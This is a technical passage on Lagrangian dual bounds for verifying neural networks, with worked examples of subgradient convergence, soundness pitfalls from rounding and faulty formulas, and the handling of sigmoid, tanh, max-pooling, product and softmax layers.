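$$\begin{aligned} \mu^l &\leftarrow \mu^l - \alpha_t \left(\hat{z}^l - W^l \hat{x}^l - b^l\right), \\ \lambda^l &\leftarrow \lambda^l - \alpha_t \left(\hat{x}^{l+1} - h(\hat{z}^l)\right). \end{aligned}$$

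If a maximiser $\hat{z}^l_k$ is larger than the value the linear layer produces from $\hat{x}^l$, the step lowers $\mu^l_k$, so large values of $z^l_k$ add less to the objective in the next maximisation. The multipliers can have either sign, so the update needs no correction. With inequality constraints, negative multipliers would have to be reset to 0 after each step.

Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020) set up a related dual in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*. Each pre-activation has two copies, one for the layer that produces it and one for the layer that takes it as input. The slope in their method is the difference between the two copies.

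The running example shows how the method behaves. Start at $(0, 0)$ with a constant step size of $0.25$. Where several values tie for a maximum, choose $z_1 = 1$, $z_2 = 0$ and $x = 0$. The slope is then $(\hat{z}_1 - \hat{x},\ \hat{z}_2 - \hat{x})$, and the first six evaluations are:

| Evaluation | Multipliers $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ | Maximisers $(\hat{z}_1, \hat{z}_2, \hat{x})$ | Slope | Bound | Smallest bound so far |
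|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(0, 0)$ | $(1, 0, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | $(-0.25, 0)$ | $(1, 0, 1)$ | $(0, -1)$ | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | $(-0.25, 0.25)$ | $(1, 0, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | $(-0.5, 0.25)$ | $(1, 0, 1)$ | $(0, -1)$ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | $(-0.5, 0.5)$ | $(1, 0, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | $(-0.75, 0.5)$ | $(-1, 0, 1)$ | $(-2, -1)$ | 1 | 0.5 |

All six bounds are valid, since none is below 0. But they do not improve at every step, and the sixth is twice the fifth. At the fifth evaluation, the multipliers are already optimal, but the tie-breaking rule selects a maximiser whose slope is not zero, so the method moves away from the minimum. Davenport (2020) warns that, in general, the method can leave a solution it has already reached when step sizes are chosen in advance. Boyd writes in *Subgradient Methods* that the method is "not a descent method", so one keeps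 track of the best point found.

If the run continues, the seventh evaluation, at $(-0.25, 0.75)$, gives a bound of $1.25$, which is worse than plain interval arithmetic. The slope there is $(2, 1)$, and the next step returns to $(-0.75, 0.5)$. From then on, the method alternates between the bounds $1$ and $1.25$ forever. A program that returned its latest bound would therefore return $1$ or $1.25$, while a program that kept the smallest would return $0.5$.

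### When the method converges

The method works, despite these jumps, because a small enough step brings the multipliers closer to a minimiser even when it raises $g$. Let $u_t$ contain all the multipliers at step $t$, let $s_t$ be the subgradient there, and let $u^*$ be a minimiser of $g$. The linear function with slope $s_t$ that touches $g$ at $u_t$ never exceeds $g$, so $g(u^*) \ge g(u_t) + s_t \cdot (u^* - u_t)$. Expanding the squared distance after a step and using this inequality gives

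$$\|u_{t+1} - u^*\|^2 \;\le\; \|u_t - u^*\|^2 - 2\alpha_t \left(g(u_t) - g(u^*)\right) + \alpha_t^2 \|s_t\|^2.$$

The middle term reduces the distance from the multipliers to $u^*$ and is proportional to the step size. The last term increases that distance, but is proportional to the square of the step size. In the running example, the first step leaves the bound at 1 but reduces the distance to $(-0.5, 0.5)$ from about $0.71$ to $0.56$.

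Adding these inequalities over $k$ steps leads to the guarantee that Davenport gives for the smallest value found:

$$\min_{0 \le t < k} g(u_t) - g(u^*) \;\le\; \frac{\|u_0 - u^*\|^2 + \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \alpha_t^2 \|s_t\|^2}{2 \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \alpha_t}.$$

Suppose that no subgradient is longer than some number $G$. Such a number exists here because the intermediate bounds keep every maximiser in a bounded region. With a constant step size $\alpha$, the right-hand side approaches $\alpha G^2 / 2$ and then stops shrinking, so the guarantee only promises to get within that distance of the minimum. To make it go to 0, the step sizes should satisfy

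$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \alpha_t = \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \alpha_t^2 < \infty,$$

as $\alpha_t = 1/(t+1)$ does. The first condition lets the multipliers travel any distance, and the second keeps the accumulated overshoot finite. Step sizes that go to 0 while their sum stays infinite are also enough, which allows the slower decrease $\alpha_t = 1/\sqrt{t+1}$.

Convergence can be slow. By the formula, getting within $\epsilon$ of the minimum takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the error takes four times as many steps. Lecture slides from CMU describe a step size due to Polyak, $\alpha_t = (g(u_t) - g(u^*)) / \|s_t\|^2$, which minimises the right-hand side of the distance inequality. With this step size, the iterates in the running example go from $(0, 0)$ to $(-0.5, 0)$ and then to the minimum at $(-0.5, 0.5)$. But computing it requires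 the minimum value $g(u^*)$, which is usually unknown.

These conditions affect only how tight the bound becomes. If the step sizes violate them, the method may never approach the minimum, but every bound it computes is still valid.

### Stopping early

Dvijotham and colleagues call their method "anytime" because one can stop the computation at any moment and still have a valid bound. If it stops during an evaluation, the smallest bound from the completed evaluations still holds. In statistics, anytime-valid inference controls the probability of error when someone repeatedly looks at incoming data. Here, every evaluation proves an inequality without relying on probability, so we can compute a thousand bounds and keep the smallest without correcting for the number of evaluations.

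Suppose the property is $y \le 0.8$, so that $d = -0.8$. This lowers every bound in the table by $0.8$. The first two evaluations give $0.2$, which is too high to prove the property. The third gives $-0.05$, which is low enough. The computation can stop there, although better multipliers exist.

Now suppose the property is $y \le 0.3$. It is true, since the output is always 0, but the smallest bound any multipliers can give is $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$, so the method never proves it. Users cannot tell from the bounds alone that continuing is pointless, because a positive bound could also come from multipliers that are still far from the best ones. In practice, they set a time limit or switch to a tighter method.

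Early stopping also helps when the dual method computes the intermediate bounds. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that one can stop the computation for each neuron early and use the bound reached so far. Bunel and colleagues mention that early stopping is also useful inside a complete verifier, where the user can choose to spend more time on each case to get a tighter bound.

### Why a half-solved linear program may prove nothing

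Some optimisation methods cannot stop early like this. The layer-wise hull relaxation replaces the graph of each activation function with its convex hull. For a ReLU with $z \in [-1, 1]$, the hull is the triangle with corners $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, and the relaxed problem is a linear program. In the running example, its maximum is $0.5$, which is also the smallest value of $g$. Once a solver has found this maximum, we have a valid upper bound on the maximum violation.

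Before then, a solver that works on the program directly has only a feasible point, one that satisfies all the constraints. One such point has $x = z_1 = z_2 = 0$, with an output of 0 for the first ReLU and $0.5$ for the second. Both input-output pairs lie in the triangle, and the objective is $-0.5$. If the solver stopped here, taking this value as an upper bound would give $y \le -0.5$, which is false for every input. The value of a feasible point is a lower bound on the relaxed maximum, and it can lie above or below the true maximum violation.

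The objective of the linear program's dual bounds the relaxed maximum from above at every dual-feasible point, so a solver that stops at such a point still has a valid bound. The dual simplex method, common in commercial solvers, moves through dual-feasible points, but Bunel and colleagues object that each iteration is so slow that tight bounds take a great deal of computation. Steps on the Lagrangian dual take little computation, and its multipliers are unconstrained, so every vector of multipliers is feasible.

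### Intermediate bounds that leave something out

The first step of the proof, that every real run is among the candidates, fails if an intermediate bound is wrong. Take a network with a single neuron, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for $x \in [-1, 1]$, whose maximum is 1. Suppose a bug sets the upper limit on $z$ to $0.5$. With multiplier 0, the dual function gives $0.5$, and the program reports a proof of $y \le 0.6$. This is false at $x = 1$, where $y = 1$. The run on that input has $z = 1$, which is above the limit, so the maximisation excluded it.

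Branch and bound makes this mistake easier to make, because each limit is then valid only for certain inputs. A limit computed for $x \in [-1, 1]$ also holds on the smaller interval $[0, 1]$, so a verifier can keep using its limits after it splits a case. It cannot use a limit computed for $[0, 1]$ on inputs in $[-1, 0]$.

For some networks, no finite limits exist. *Make Sure You're Unsure* applies a generalised form of the method to Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are random. If the weights follow a normal distribution, a neuron's value can be arbitrarily large, so the paper suggests using limits that hold with high probability. The guarantee is then also probabilistic, because the argument doesn't cover the rare runs outside the limits.

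### Inner maxima that are too small

To evaluate $g$, a program has to solve the small maximisation problems for the neurons, the hidden activations and the input. The third step of the proof uses their true maxima. A suboptimal candidate gives too low a value, so the total may fall below the maximum violation.

At $(-0.5, 0.5)$ in the running example, the first neuron's term is largest at $z_1 = -1$ or $z_1 = 1$, where it equals $0.5$. Suppose a faulty solver returns $z_1 = 0$, where the term is 0. For the second neuron, it returns $z_2 = -1$, where the term is $-0.5$, although $z_2 = 0$ would give 0. Since the input term is 0, the program would report an upper bound of $-0.5$, which is below the true maximum of 0 even though the multipliers are the best possible.

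A ReLU has only two or three points to check, so errors of this kind are easy to avoid. Smooth functions leave more room for them. Dvijotham and colleagues note that one can solve the problem for a single neuron by trying many points on a grid, but the true maximum usually lies between two grid points, and the best grid value is then too low. One can correct for this if the activation function has a known steepest slope $M$. The function $\mu z - \lambda h(z)$ can rise by at most $|\mu| + |\lambda| M$ per unit of $z$. If the grid includes both ends of the interval and its points are $\delta$ apart, adding

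$$\left(|\mu| + |\lambda| M\right) \frac{\delta}{2}$$

to the best grid value gives a number that is never too small. For a sigmoid, $M = \tfrac14$. With $\mu = \lambda = 1$ and a spacing of $0.01$, the correction is $0.00625$ per neuron. Over a thousand neurons it adds up to $6.25$, which would spoil most bounds, so exact formulas are well worth having.

An error in a formula can also make the bound invalid. The appendix of Dvijotham and colleagues correctly derives the best interior point for the sigmoid by applying the inverse sigmoid to a certain number, but the definition used in the final formula omits the inverse. For $\mu = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$ and $z \in [-4, 4]$, the true maximum is about $-0.319$, attained near $z = -2.06$. The printed formula gives about $-0.418$, which is below the true maximum, so a program that copied it literally would not be sound.

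If we replace an inner maximum with a larger number, the total can only grow, so it is still an upper bound on the maximum violation. We can therefore use an upper bound on an inner maximum when it is too hard to compute exactly.

Only the final bound has to be rigorous, so the algorithm in *Make Sure You're Unsure* allows approximate inner solutions during the search, as long as they give a useful direction for updating the multipliers. For the final multipliers, it computes either the exact value of the dual function or a guaranteed upper bound on it. Methods that use approximate eigenvectors during the search need the same kind of final check.

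### Rounding in the verifier

So far the argument has assumed exact arithmetic. Computers usually work with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so they round the result of almost every operation. The computed value of $g$ can therefore be slightly smaller than the true one. If the true value is $0.000001$ and the computed one is $-0.000001$, the program reports a proof even though the true value does not give one.

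Linear programming has faced this problem for longer. Neumaier and Shcherbina, in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming*, gave an example with small integers throughout on which many of the best solvers of the time failed. Their remedy is to clean up the solver's answer afterwards. Hoen and Gleixner (2024), in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, describe a version of the repair, which looks like this for a maximisation problem. Suppose we want to maximise $q \cdot v$ subject to $Av \le p$ and $\underline{v} \le v \le \overline{v}$. A floating-point solver returns multipliers $y \ge 0$ that should satisfy certain dual equations but miss them by a small residual $r = q - A^\top y$. For every feasible $v$,

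$$q \cdot v \;=\; y \cdot Av + r \cdot v \;\le\; p \cdot y + [r]_+ \cdot \overline{v} + [r]_- \cdot \underline{v}.$$

The right-hand side is a valid bound for any $y \ge 0$, however inaccurate the solver was. The residual loosens the bound only slightly if it is small and the limits on $v$ are moderate. If a limit is infinite, the bound can be infinite.

The last two terms have the same form as the hidden-activation term $f_l$ in the Lagrangian dual, with $a^l = \lambda^{l-1} - (W^l)^\top \mu^l$ in place of the residual. The Lagrangian dual therefore already includes this repair. Rounding is also a reason to keep limits on $x^l$ after dropping the $\lambda$ multipliers. Setting $\lambda^{l-1} = (W^l)^\top \mu^l$ would make $a^l$ zero in exact arithmetic, but rounding usually leaves tiny nonzero coefficients. These add only a tiny amount to the bound if $x^l$ has finite limits, but otherwise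 they make the exact value of $g$ for the rounded multipliers infinite.

The remaining task is to add up the terms without rounding below the true total. Directed rounding does this by making the processor round every result up, or every result down, instead of to the nearest number. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) uses it to keep the computed maximum of a linear function over a box at least as large as the true maximum, which is the operation $f_l$ needs. A program would compute a lower and an upper value for each coefficient in $a^l$, combine them with the two limits on the neuron, and take the largest of the four products, rounded up. The multipliers don't need directed rounding, because every finite floating-point number is an exact number and weak duality holds for all of them. Only the final evaluation has to be rigorous, and the thousands of steps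 before it can use ordinary fast arithmetic.

Exact solvers for integer programs divide the work in the same way. *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming* (2021) describes a solver that first solves each linear program in floating point and then turns the result into a valid dual bound. The fastest way to do this needs only directed rounding and interval arithmetic. Another method adjusts the multipliers until they satisfy the dual constraints exactly. *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* found this faster than solving a series of linear programs in exact arithmetic. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) includes an exact mode that weights constraints by floating-point multipliers and uses directed rounding to combine them into valid new ones.

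To see how often rounding matters in practice, Hoen and Gleixner checked the solver SCIP's decisions to close branches of its search on 57 numerically easy problems and 50 difficult ones. In the vast majority of cases, exact arithmetic confirmed every decision, and where errors occurred, they usually affected fewer than ten branches. These results are reassuring for scheduling or logistics, but less so for a security guarantee, because an attacker can look for the exceptions.

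*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) develops an efficient search for inputs that contradict the robustness claims of a complete verifier, and constructs networks on which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results. Rounding is much less likely to invalidate a bound well below 0 than one that barely reaches it, but only a calculation of the possible error can establish that the margin is large enough.

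### Rounding in the network

Even a bound computed without error may not hold for the deployed network, because the equations $z^l = W^l x^l + b^l$ and $x^{l+1} = h(z^l)$ define a network in exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its results. Near one million, neighbouring numbers in the common 32-bit floating-point format are $0.0625$ apart, so the calculation $(x + 10^6) - 10^6$ returns $0.0625$ for $x = 0.04$. The program therefore violates the property "the output is at most $0.05$ for every $x$ from 0 to $0.05$", even though the exact formula satisfies it. The proof does not cover the deployed run because its rounded values do not satisfy the layer equations, so the multiplier terms do not vanish.

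Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, used this effect to attack a verifier that bounds how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. The verifier's own calculations are exact, and it has a machine-checked proof of correctness, but the proof assumes that the network also uses exact arithmetic. Murray took a digit classifier, added a bias of one million to every neuron in its last hidden layer, and adjusted the output biases to cancel the change. In exact arithmetic, the network behaves almost as before. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers cause large rounding errors that do not cancel. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% originally, and the verifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the certified distance that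 the network classified differently when run.

The danger was much smaller without such tampering. On three normally trained image classifiers, the same search found no counterexample for any certified test image at the usual perturbation sizes. Counterexamples existed for other inputs, but only at perturbation sizes of about two millionths or less. The verifier cannot distinguish a tampered network from an untampered one, because the two look almost the same in exact arithmetic.

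A Lagrangian bound can allow for rounding if we know a number $\delta$ such that, for every allowed input, the specification function computed by the deployed network is within $\delta$ of its exact value. A dual bound of $-\delta$ or less then proves the property for the deployed network. It is hard to find a $\delta$ that covers every allowed input and is still small enough to be useful. Murray derives such a margin for networks with ReLU and a few similar activation functions, and subtracts it in a robustness check.

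Accounting for rounding can lower a tool's verified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the tool certifies. The size of the loss depends heavily on the number format. Murray compared the new check with GPUPoly, a bound propagation tool that also accounts for rounding, on five image classifiers. In 64-bit arithmetic, neither tool lost any certificates. In 32-bit arithmetic, the best version of Murray's check kept at least 98.3% of its verified accuracy on four of the classifiers and 76.6% on the fifth. GPUPoly kept 99.6% on one classifier but between 1.3% and 70.0% on the others, even though the comparison counted its rounding errors leniently. GPUPoly adds an allowance for rounding at every multiplication in its analysis, and these allowances build up through the layers. A Lagrangian verifier that handled rounding inside each layer equation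 might face a similar build-up, though nobody seems to have measured it.

One can also verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding, instead of the equations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such tasks. In the basic configuration, ESBMC solved 162 correctly, gave no wrong answers, and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC solved 371 correctly but gave wrong answers on 121.

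Most neural network verifiers do neither. Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the tools that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot also see a significant gap between the soundness of these methods in theory and in their implementations.

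## Handling different activation functions

The activation function $h$ appears in only one part of the dual function, the small problem for each neuron:

$$\tilde f(\lambda, \mu) = \max_{\underline{z} \le z \le \overline{z}} \ \mu z - \lambda h(z).$$

If we can solve this problem for a new activation function, or bound its value from above, we can verify networks that use the function. The other terms of the dual function stay the same. For a ReLU, we only need to check two or three points. Smooth functions take a little more work because the maximum can lie at a point inside the interval where the slope of $\mu z - \lambda h(z)$ is zero.

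### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ has slope $\sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$, so a stationary point has to satisfy

$$\mu = \lambda\, \sigma(z)\,(1 - \sigma(z)).$$

If $\lambda = 0$, the objective is linear and we only need to check the two ends of the interval. Otherwise, let $r = \mu / \lambda$. The sigmoid's slope has range $(0, \tfrac14]$, so stationary points exist only if $0 < r \le \tfrac14$. For any other $r$, the objective either increases or decreases throughout the interval, so the maximum is again at one of the ends.

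When stationary points exist, the equation is quadratic in $\sigma(z)$, with solutions $\sigma(z) = \tfrac12\big(1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 4r}\big)$. The inverse sigmoid, $\sigma^{-1}(s) = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$, turns them into values of $z$:

$$z_{\pm} = \pm \log \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 - 4r}}{1 - \sqrt{1 - 4r}}.$$

Dvijotham and colleagues evaluate the objective at both $z_-$ and $z_+$, but one of them is enough. The sigmoid curves upwards to the left of 0 and downwards to the right. Subtracting $\lambda \sigma(z)$ with $\lambda > 0$ reverses this curvature, so $z_-$ is a local maximum and $z_+$ a local minimum. If $\lambda < 0$, $z_+$ is the local maximum instead. We therefore only need to compare the objective at the two ends of the interval and at the local maximum, if it lies in the interval.

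Take $\mu = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$ and $z \in [-4, 4]$. Then $r = 0.1$ and the stationary points are about $\pm 2.063$.

| $z$ | $0.1 z - \sigma(z)$ | |
|---|---|---|
| $-4$ | $-0.418$ | left end |
| $-2.063$ | $-0.319$ | local maximum |
| $2.063$ | $-0.681$ | local minimum |
| $4$ | $-0.582$ | right end |

The maximum is about $-0.319$, at $z = -2.063$. On the shorter interval $[-1, 4]$, which excludes that point, the maximum is about $-0.369$, at the left end.

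The same calculation applies to a sigmoid version of the running example, in which both neurons receive the same input $x \in [-4, 4]$ and $y = \sigma(z_1) - \sigma(z_2)$. The true output is always 0, while interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of $\sigma(4) - \sigma(-4) \approx 0.964$. With multipliers $(-0.1, 0.1)$, the input term is 0. The second neuron has $\mu = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the case in the table, so it contributes $-0.319$. The first has $\mu = -0.1$ and $\lambda = -1$. Its ratio $r$ is also $0.1$, but its maximum is at $+2.063$, where the value is $0.681$. Adding these terms gives a bound of about $0.362$.

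Better multipliers, about $(-0.145, 0.145)$, lower the bound to $0.199$. With these multipliers, the second neuron's term reaches its maximum at two points, one near $-1.54$ and one at the right end, and the first neuron's term reaches its maximum at their mirror images. Any change to these multipliers would raise the bound, for the same reason as in the ReLU example.

The function tanh is a stretched and shifted sigmoid, $\tanh(z) = 2\sigma(2z) - 1$. Its slope is $1 - \tanh^2(z)$, which takes the values above 0 up to 1. Stationary points therefore exist only if $0 < r \le 1$, and they are

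$$z_{\pm} = \pm \operatorname{artanh} \sqrt{1 - r}.$$

Again, $z_-$ is the local maximum if $\lambda > 0$, and $z_+$ if $\lambda < 0$. Dvijotham and colleagues print the positive root twice in their appendix, so a program that copied the appendix would miss the maximum whenever it lies at the negative root. For $\mu = 0.4$, $\lambda = 1$ and $z \in [-2, 2]$, the true maximum is about $0.362$, at $z = -1.03$. The program would instead return the value at the left end, $0.164$, which is too low.

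The same method works for other activation functions. The exponential linear unit (ELU) equals $z$ for $z \ge 0$ and $e^z - 1$ for $z < 0$. Setting the objective's slope to zero for $z < 0$ gives $z = \log r$, which is a maximum if $\lambda > 0$ and $0 < r < 1$. Otherwise, the maximum is at one of the ends. The leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small positive number, has two linear pieces, so we check the same three points as for the ReLU.

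### Max-pooling

A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of several inputs, $\max(z_1, \dots, z_t)$. Image classifiers use it to shrink a grid of values by keeping only the largest in each small window. The output depends on all the inputs in the window, so the problem no longer splits into one problem per neuron. Each input has its own multiplier $\mu_j$, the output has a single $\lambda$, and we need

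$$\max_{\underline{z} \le z \le \overline{z}} \ \sum_{j=1}^{t} \mu_j z_j - \lambda \max(z_1, \dots, z_t).$$

We can solve it by considering each possible winner in turn. Suppose $z_i$ is the largest input, with value $v$. The objective then contains $(\mu_i - \lambda) v$. Every other input can be at most $v$, so it goes to $\min(\overline{z}_j, v)$ if $\mu_j \ge 0$ and to $\underline{z}_j$ if $\mu_j < 0$. This leaves a function of $v$ alone:

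$$\varphi_i(v) = (\mu_i - \lambda)\, v + \sum_{j \ne i,\ \mu_j \ge 0} \mu_j \min(\overline{z}_j, v) + \sum_{j \ne i,\ \mu_j < 0} \mu_j\, \underline{z}_j.$$

The largest input cannot be smaller than any input's lower limit, so $v$ ranges from the largest of the lower limits to $\overline{z}_i$. If $\overline{z}_i$ is below the start of this range, input $i$ can never be the largest and we skip it. The function $\varphi_i$ is piecewise linear, and its slope only decreases because an input stops growing with $v$ once it reaches its upper limit. This function is therefore largest at one end of the range or at one of the other inputs' upper limits. Checking these points for every $i$ and keeping the largest value solves the problem exactly.

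For example, let $z_1 \in [0, 2]$, $z_2 \in [1, 3]$, $\mu = (1, 1)$ and $\lambda = 1.5$. Then $v$ is at least 1. If $z_1$ is the larger, $\varphi_1(v) = -0.5v + v$, which has its maximum of 1 at $v = 2$. If $z_2$ is the larger, $\varphi_2(v) = -0.5v + \min(2, v)$, which rises from $0.5$ at $v = 1$ to 1 at $v = 2$, the upper limit of $z_1$, and falls back to $0.5$ at $v = 3$. The overall maximum is therefore 1, at $z = (2, 2)$.

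The printed version of this formula has a minus sign in front of $(\mu_i - \lambda)$ that should be a plus. With $\lambda = 0.5$ in the same example, the true maximum is $3.5$, at $z = (2, 3)$, but the printed formula gives 1. The printed formula also allows the winner to fall below another input's lower limit, which is less serious because it can only loosen the bound.

The calculation assumes that each value belongs to only one window. If windows overlap, a linear layer can first copy the shared values, and its equations get multipliers like any others.

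### A fallback for other functions

For some functions, the equation for the stationary points has no convenient solution. We can then use an upper bound on the maximum instead. On an interval $[a, b]$ where $h$ is monotone, meaning that it only rises or only falls, each of the two terms is largest at one of the ends:

$$\max_{a \le z \le b} \ \mu z - \lambda h(z) \ \le \ \max(\mu a,\, \mu b) + \max(-\lambda h(a),\, -\lambda h(b)).$$

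The bound is weak on a long interval because the right-hand side may use $a$ in one term and $b$ in the other, although $z$ can only take one value. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore split the neuron's interval into pieces, apply the formula to each piece, and take the largest result.

In the sigmoid case above, the true maximum was $-0.319$. Treating $[-4, 4]$ as a single piece gives a bound of $0.382$, eight equal pieces give $-0.219$, and eighty give $-0.309$. When $h$ is increasing and $\mu$ and $\lambda$ are both positive, the bound on a piece $[a, b]$ is $\mu b - \lambda h(a)$. This equals the objective at $a$ plus $\mu(b - a)$, so the error is at most $\mu$ times the width of the piece. If $\mu$ and $\lambda$ have opposite signs, both terms peak at the same endpoint, and the formula is exact without splitting the interval.

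The formula that Dvijotham and colleagues give for general functions can fail if $h$ is not monotone on each piece, a condition they do not state. For example, if $h(z) = \sin z$ on $[0, \pi]$, with $\mu = 0$ and $\lambda = -1$, the true maximum is 1, at $\pi/2$, but the formula gives 0 because the sine is 0 at both ends. Splitting the interval wherever $h$ switches between increasing and decreasing fixes this, as does replacing $h(a)$ and $h(b)$ with the smallest and largest values of $h$ on the piece.

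Non-monotonic activation functions also need care in the intermediate bounds. The Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), which is common in transformers, falls until about $z = -0.75$ and then rises. On $[-2, 0]$, its values at the endpoints are about $-0.05$ and 0, but it reaches $-0.17$ in between, so the output interval has to include that minimum.

### The 2018 image experiments

Dvijotham and colleagues tested the method on classifiers for two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object). They focused on sigmoid and tanh networks because, for ReLU networks, the best dual bound is one that linear programming already gave.

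The experiments bounded the adversarial error rate, the share of test images for which some change of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel leads to a wrong label. The share of images on which an attack succeeded gave a lower bound, and the share that the verifier failed to certify gave an upper bound. The attack used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm. The verifier had 300 seconds for each pair of test image and wrong label, or up to 45 minutes per image with nine wrong labels.

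For each network, they plotted these two bounds against $\epsilon$, together with an upper bound from a semidefinite programming method by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang. (Semidefinite programs are convex problems over matrices, and usually take more computation to solve than linear ones.) For $\epsilon$ up to about 2 pixel units, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 255, the verified curve almost met the attack curve, so both had to be close to the true rate. The semidefinite method gave a useful bound only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden units. It applies only to networks with one hidden layer, so the plots for deeper networks show it as giving no information.

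A second set of plots shows networks trained on attacked images, which usually makes a network harder to attack. These networks had several layers, and the semidefinite method did not apply to them. Dvijotham and colleagues believed their bounds for a CIFAR-10 network were the first non-trivial ones for that dataset, though they called the network's quality "rather poor". According to *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the same work, that network had two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs, and the sigmoid networks in the main comparison classified MNIST digits. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore not evidence about smooth activation functions.

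Dvijotham and colleagues also conceded that others had stronger results for larger perturbations. Raghunathan and colleagues had used $\epsilon = 0.1$ on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 26 pixel units, as had Kolter and Wong. The results are hard to compare directly because both groups had trained their networks to make the verification bound small, whereas the dual method accepted networks from any training procedure.

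### Products

The method also handles many other parts of modern networks easily. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham and colleagues point out that batch normalisation is linear once training has fixed its parameters, and that skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, fit with a suitable choice of weights. Attention layers, the central component of transformers, are harder to handle.

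An attention layer works on a list of tokens, such as words or patches of an image. It computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token. The dot product of one token's query with another's key is a score. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer's output for that token is the weighted average of the values. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes this as two matrix multiplications and a softmax. Both factors in each multiplication depend on the input, so neither multiplication is a linear layer.

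A single product $pq$ is easy to handle. The small problem is to maximise

$$\mu_p\, p + \mu_q\, q - \lambda\, pq$$

over a rectangle. With $q$ fixed, the expression is linear in $p$, and with $p$ fixed it is linear in $q$, so the maximum is at one of the four corners.

In a matrix multiplication, however, each entry of a query is multiplied by an entry of every token's key. Because these products share factors, the joint problem no longer splits into separate problems over rectangles. Maximising the joint objective over a box is NP-hard in general. One can restore the split by giving each product its own copies of its factors and attaching multipliers to the equations between the copies, but the relaxation then allows the copies to differ.

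Treating a square as a product can loosen the dual bound. For example, a network that computes $-x^2$ for $x \in [-1, 1]$ has a maximum of 0. If we treat the square as a product of two copies $p$ and $q$ of $x$, the small problem is to maximise $\mu_p p + \mu_q q - pq$. At the corners $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, its values are $1 + \mu_p - \mu_q$ and $1 - \mu_p + \mu_q$, which average 1. The dual bound is therefore at least 1 for every choice of multipliers, which is no better than interval arithmetic. If we instead treat the square as an activation function $h(x) = x^2$, we can solve the small problem exactly and the bound is 0. The bound therefore depends on how we divide the network into operations, even when the function is the same.

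Verifiers based on linear bounds also handle one product at a time. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* describes how to bound each product in a score and add up the bounds. The paper also says that transformer verification is "still at a very early stage".

### Softmax

For scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$, the softmax gives the weights

$$a_j(s) = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_K}}.$$

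Every score affects every weight through the denominator, so the small problem of maximising $\mu \cdot s - \lambda \cdot a(s)$ over a box of scores does not split into one problem per score.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves part of the softmax problem exactly. It optimises $c \cdot a(s)$ over the box for fixed coefficients $c$, which corresponds to $\mu = 0$ and $c = -\lambda$. Let $y_j = e^{s_j}$. If every $y_j$ except $y_i$ is fixed, the objective has the form $(c_i y_i + A)/(y_i + D)$, which is monotone in $y_i$. Each score can therefore move to one of its limits without making the objective worse, so some corner of the box is optimal.

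To maximise the objective, we need to check only $K + 1$ of the box's $2^K$ corners. We sort the coefficients $c$ and, for each $m = 0, \dots, K$, set the scores with the $m$ largest coefficients to their upper limits and the rest to their lower limits. With running sums, this takes time proportional to $K \log K$. For three scores in $[0, 1]$ and $c = (1, 0, -1)$, the four candidates give 0, $0.364$, $0.267$ and 0, so the maximum is about $0.364$.

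The result does not extend to $\mu \ne 0$. For example, with two scores and the second fixed at 0, the first weight is $\sigma(s_1)$, and the small problem can be to maximise $0.1 s_1 - \sigma(s_1)$ over $[-4, 4]$. The maximum is at $s_1 \approx -2.063$, not at an endpoint. A Lagrangian verifier could still bound the two terms separately, as in the fallback above, and split the box to tighten the bound.

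Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no valid method can do better using only $c$ and the score intervals. Any improvement has to use some link between the scores, or between the scores and the values. Multipliers on the scores are one way to keep such a link, so dropping them trades accuracy for an exact formula.

Even so, adding the formula to CROWN, a method that passes linear bounds through a network, helped considerably. The tests used small attention models and MNIST images that the models classified correctly. For telling zeros from ones with 16 tokens and $\epsilon = 0.03$, the share of certified images rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With 49 tokens, it rose from 46.5% to 92.5%. With all ten digits, the gains were much smaller in absolute terms, from 3.3% to 12.9% at $\epsilon = 0.02$ and from 0.1% to 1.2% at $\epsilon = 0.03$. Most of those images remained uncertified, even though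 MNIST is an easy dataset.

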